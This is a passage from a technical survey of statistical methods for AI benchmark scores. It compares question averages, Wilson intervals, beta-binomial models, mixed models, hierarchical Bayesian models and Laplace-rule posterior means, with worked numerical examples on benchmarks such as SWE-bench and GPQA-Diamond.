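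A sample from one repository contains no information about how much repositories differ, but other results may. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from other GSM-Symbolic questions, or from other systems' published SWE-bench results, and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets with few sources. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. However, a correlation estimated from other systems fits a typical system and may be wrong for an unusual one. The correction also failed for Pass@16, where coverage was 76% with ten templates.

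For two models that answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that estimates both pass rates and the correlation between the models' results. Arawjo found that a simpler interval, due to Bonett and Price, had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives. It adds one imaginary question that only model A passes and one that only model B passes. If A alone passes 12 of 100 questions and B alone passes 5, the adjusted shares are 13/102 and 6/102, and the gap is 6.9 points. The standard error is

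√( (13/102 + 6/102 − (7/102)²) / 102 ),

or 4.2 points, so the interval runs from −1.4 to 15.1 points. The unadjusted interval is −1.0 to 15.0, so the correction matters little here, but it prevents the interval from collapsing when two models never disagree.

Arawjo also found that the Bayesian paired method gets worse above about 125 questions. This is probably because it weights a fixed number of random guesses at the pass rates by how well they fit the results, and fewer guesses fit as the benchmark grows.

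### Estimating the mixing distribution

The methods so far estimate an average without describing how θ varies between questions. A beta-binomial model does describe this, by assuming that θ follows a beta distribution. The probability of s passes in R runs on a question is then

C(R, s) × B(a + s, b + R − s) / B(a, b),

where C(R, s) is the number of orders in which s passes can occur and B is the beta function. Fitting the model means finding the a and b that best explain the whole table of results.

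For the table at the start of this section, matching the mean and the intraclass correlation ρ gives a and b of about 0.27. The standard error of the score is then 4.24 points, compared with 4.26 from the row averages, so the interval barely changes. The beta distribution's smooth shape is wrong for this benchmark, but that doesn't affect the standard error, because the variance of the score depends only on the mean and ρ when every question has the same number of runs.

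The beta-binomial adds little even when questions have different numbers of runs, perhaps because some runs timed out. A row average's variance is Var(θ) plus the run noise divided by the number of runs, and on this benchmark Var(θ) dominates. A question with 50 runs should get only 1.1 times the weight of one with five, so weighting all questions equally loses very little precision. The beta-binomial is most useful for quantities that row averages can't supply, such as the long-run Pass@k and Pass^k that Tironi and colleagues estimated, but assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of θ can produce large errors in those estimates.

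Fitting a and b separately requires at least two runs on some questions, because with one run per question the data can identify only the mean. The same limit applies when an evaluator makes 16 runs per question to estimate Pass@16, since each question then supplies only one outcome, success or failure. Qiu points out that such data can't separate the randomness of the runs from differences between questions.

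### A random effect for every question

If several models answer the same questions, a generalized linear mixed model can analyse them together. In a simple version, the log-odds of a pass, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), are

ability of the model − difficulty of the question.

The abilities are fixed unknown numbers, while the difficulties are random effects, assumed to be draws from a normal distribution. Each model's generalized accuracy is its success rate averaged over the fitted distribution of difficulties.

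Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average of question scores gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy, averaging repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. All three methods gave similar estimates of accuracy. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, and Keller and colleagues suggest using the estimated difficulties to look for faulty questions.

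The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Suppose a model always passes questions below a certain difficulty and always fails the rest, and that its true accuracy is 50%. On 100 questions, the standard error of its score is 5 points. If the evaluator knew each question's exact difficulty from other models' results, and difficulty were normally distributed, they could estimate the centre of the distribution instead of counting passes, and the standard error would fall to 4 points.

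If difficulty doesn't follow a normal distribution, the same reasoning can give the wrong answer. Suppose 70% of questions are equally easy, 30% are equally hard, and the model's ability lies midway between the two groups. Its accuracy is 70%, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would imply 67%. With more questions of the same kinds, the interval would narrow around the wrong value. Keller and colleagues therefore claim the efficiency gain only for well-specified models, and they note that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions.

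The simple version also assumes that the same questions are hard for every model. Buran and Čadek's κ allows difficulty to vary between models, but an evaluator needs repeated runs to distinguish that variation from ordinary randomness.

### Levels with priors

Hierarchical Bayesian models extend this approach to questions within subjects and subjects within domains. Each level has its own distribution, and the evaluator supplies priors for its parameters. Estimates for small groups then move towards the average of similar groups, which is called partial pooling. Suppose subjects' pass rates follow a beta distribution with a = 12 and b = 8, so their average is 60%. A model that passes 8 of 10 questions in a subject gets an estimate of (12 + 8)/(20 + 10), or 67%. If it passes 80 of 100, the estimate is 77%, because the larger sample outweighs the prior.

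*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents software for models with several levels, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. In the first of three examples that use real evaluation results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the 95% credible intervals were 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. The paper describes conventional standard errors as much narrower and therefore misleading, but it compares 95% intervals with single standard errors. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives about 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, so the two methods nearly agree.

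Both methods also led to the same main conclusions in a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, with clear differences between the models on a coding benchmark and on a set of yes/no reading questions. This isn't surprising, because each had at least a thousand questions. The case for the hierarchical model depends on how it performs on small samples, and real results can't show whether its intervals have the right coverage there, because nobody knows the true pass rates.

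The prior can matter a lot when there are few groups. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior gave a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains was below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two domains' scores were 1.8 apart. Each domain had enough questions to determine its own estimate despite this prior, but a forecast for a third domain would depend heavily on it.

The third example used GAIA, with ten runs per task for each of four models at different levels of reasoning effort. On most of the 165 tasks, success rates were close to 0 or 1. An ordinary binomial model fits such results poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues added a beta distribution to give each task its own success rate.

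The rule for comparing two models needs care because it treats their performance as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other. A model tested on ten questions might have an interval from 30% to 85%, which would contain the interval of almost any well-measured competitor. This overlap only shows that the evaluator knows little about the first model.

### Posterior means in place of Pass@k

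Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k*, apply a separate prior to each question. With a uniform prior and pass/fail scoring, the estimate for a question with s passes in n runs is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. The evaluator averages these estimates over the benchmark and combines their variances into a credible interval. The method also handles graded answers.

In simulations with known success rates, this average recovered the true ranking of models with fewer runs than Pass@k. Hariri and colleagues found the same pattern on four sets of competition mathematics problems, using a ranking based on many runs as the reference. They also prove that, with a uniform prior, this average ranks models identically to the ordinary average score, so it improves on Pass@k but not on the simple average. The reference ranking used average success, so the comparison doesn't show which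 model is better for a user who can retry until an answer works.

They also tested priors based on results from an earlier version of each model. These priors improved the rankings when there were few new runs, but with as many as 16 old runs per question, the old results eventually made the rankings worse.

The credible interval describes benchmark accuracy, because it treats the questions as fixed. A uniform prior on each question can still put the interval far from the true accuracy. Suppose a model always passes 80 of 100 questions and always fails the other 20. After five runs on each question, the estimates are 6/7 for the questions it passes and 1/7 for the others, with an average of 71.4%. The 95% interval is 69.0% to 73.9%, although the true benchmark accuracy is 80%. The prior moves each estimate towards one half by 1/7, but 80 estimates move down and only 20 move up, so the errors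 don't cancel in the average.

The rankings stay the same because every model's score moves towards 50% by the same proportion. Hariri and colleagues also give a conversion back to the ordinary average, which here multiplies the standard deviation by 7/5. The converted interval is centred on the observed 80% and runs from 76.6% to 83.4%.

One recommendation is to declare a winner only when two credible intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than a 5% test. If the two scores are independent and equally precise, they must differ by 3.9 standard errors of a single score, compared with 2.8 for the usual unpaired test. The rule also doesn't account for question difficulty shared by both models, which pairing would cancel.

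### Simple averages or a model

| Method | Main assumptions | Data needed | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question averages or question bootstrap | Separately drawn questions, and enough of them | One run per question | Too narrow with few questions or scores near 0% or 100% |
| Wilson interval | Independent pass/fail results | One run per question | Far too narrow if it counts repeated runs as new questions |
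| Beta-binomial | θ follows a beta distribution | Two or more runs on some questions | Poor forecasts of Pass@k and Pass^k beyond the observed runs |
| Mixed model | Normal difficulties, usually in the same order for every model | Several models, with repeated runs to check the shared order | Biased accuracy if difficulty has another shape |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Distributions and priors at every level | Several groups at each level | The prior decides when there are few groups |
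| Uniform prior on each question | Success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 | One run per question | Pulls scores towards 50% |

Simple averages need no assumption about the shape of the mixing distribution, and a reader can check the result in a spreadsheet. They also leave the evaluator fewer choices. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that choosing priors gives researchers extra freedom, but argue that stating the priors openly lets others criticise the choice. Simplicity also has practical value, since a survey cited by Arawjo found that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

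A statistical model is worth its extra assumptions when the evaluator wants something that averages can't provide. For example, an evaluator with eight questions in each of 30 subjects can use partial pooling to get steadier estimates for individual subjects. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Bayesian models for measures that aren't simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. Their bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow.

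For one model's score on 100 or more questions, a confidence interval computed from the question averages is usually enough, unless nearly all of the averages are 0 or nearly all are 1. On a smaller benchmark with one run per question, the Wilson interval is the better default. With data from only one repository, neither method can estimate differences between repositories, and a hierarchical model can do so only by relying on its prior or on data from elsewhere.

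An evaluator who fits a model can check it by comparing its predictions with the table of passes. For the results at the start of this section, a model with one success rate for every question predicts about 6 questions with all passes or all fails. The table has 60, so that model is clearly wrong. The beta distribution with a = b = 0.281 predicts 63, and the true mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 predicts 59. With 100 questions, an evaluator can't distinguish these two with this check. The difference between them doesn't matter for the interval around the average score, but it does for long-run forecasts such as Pass^60.
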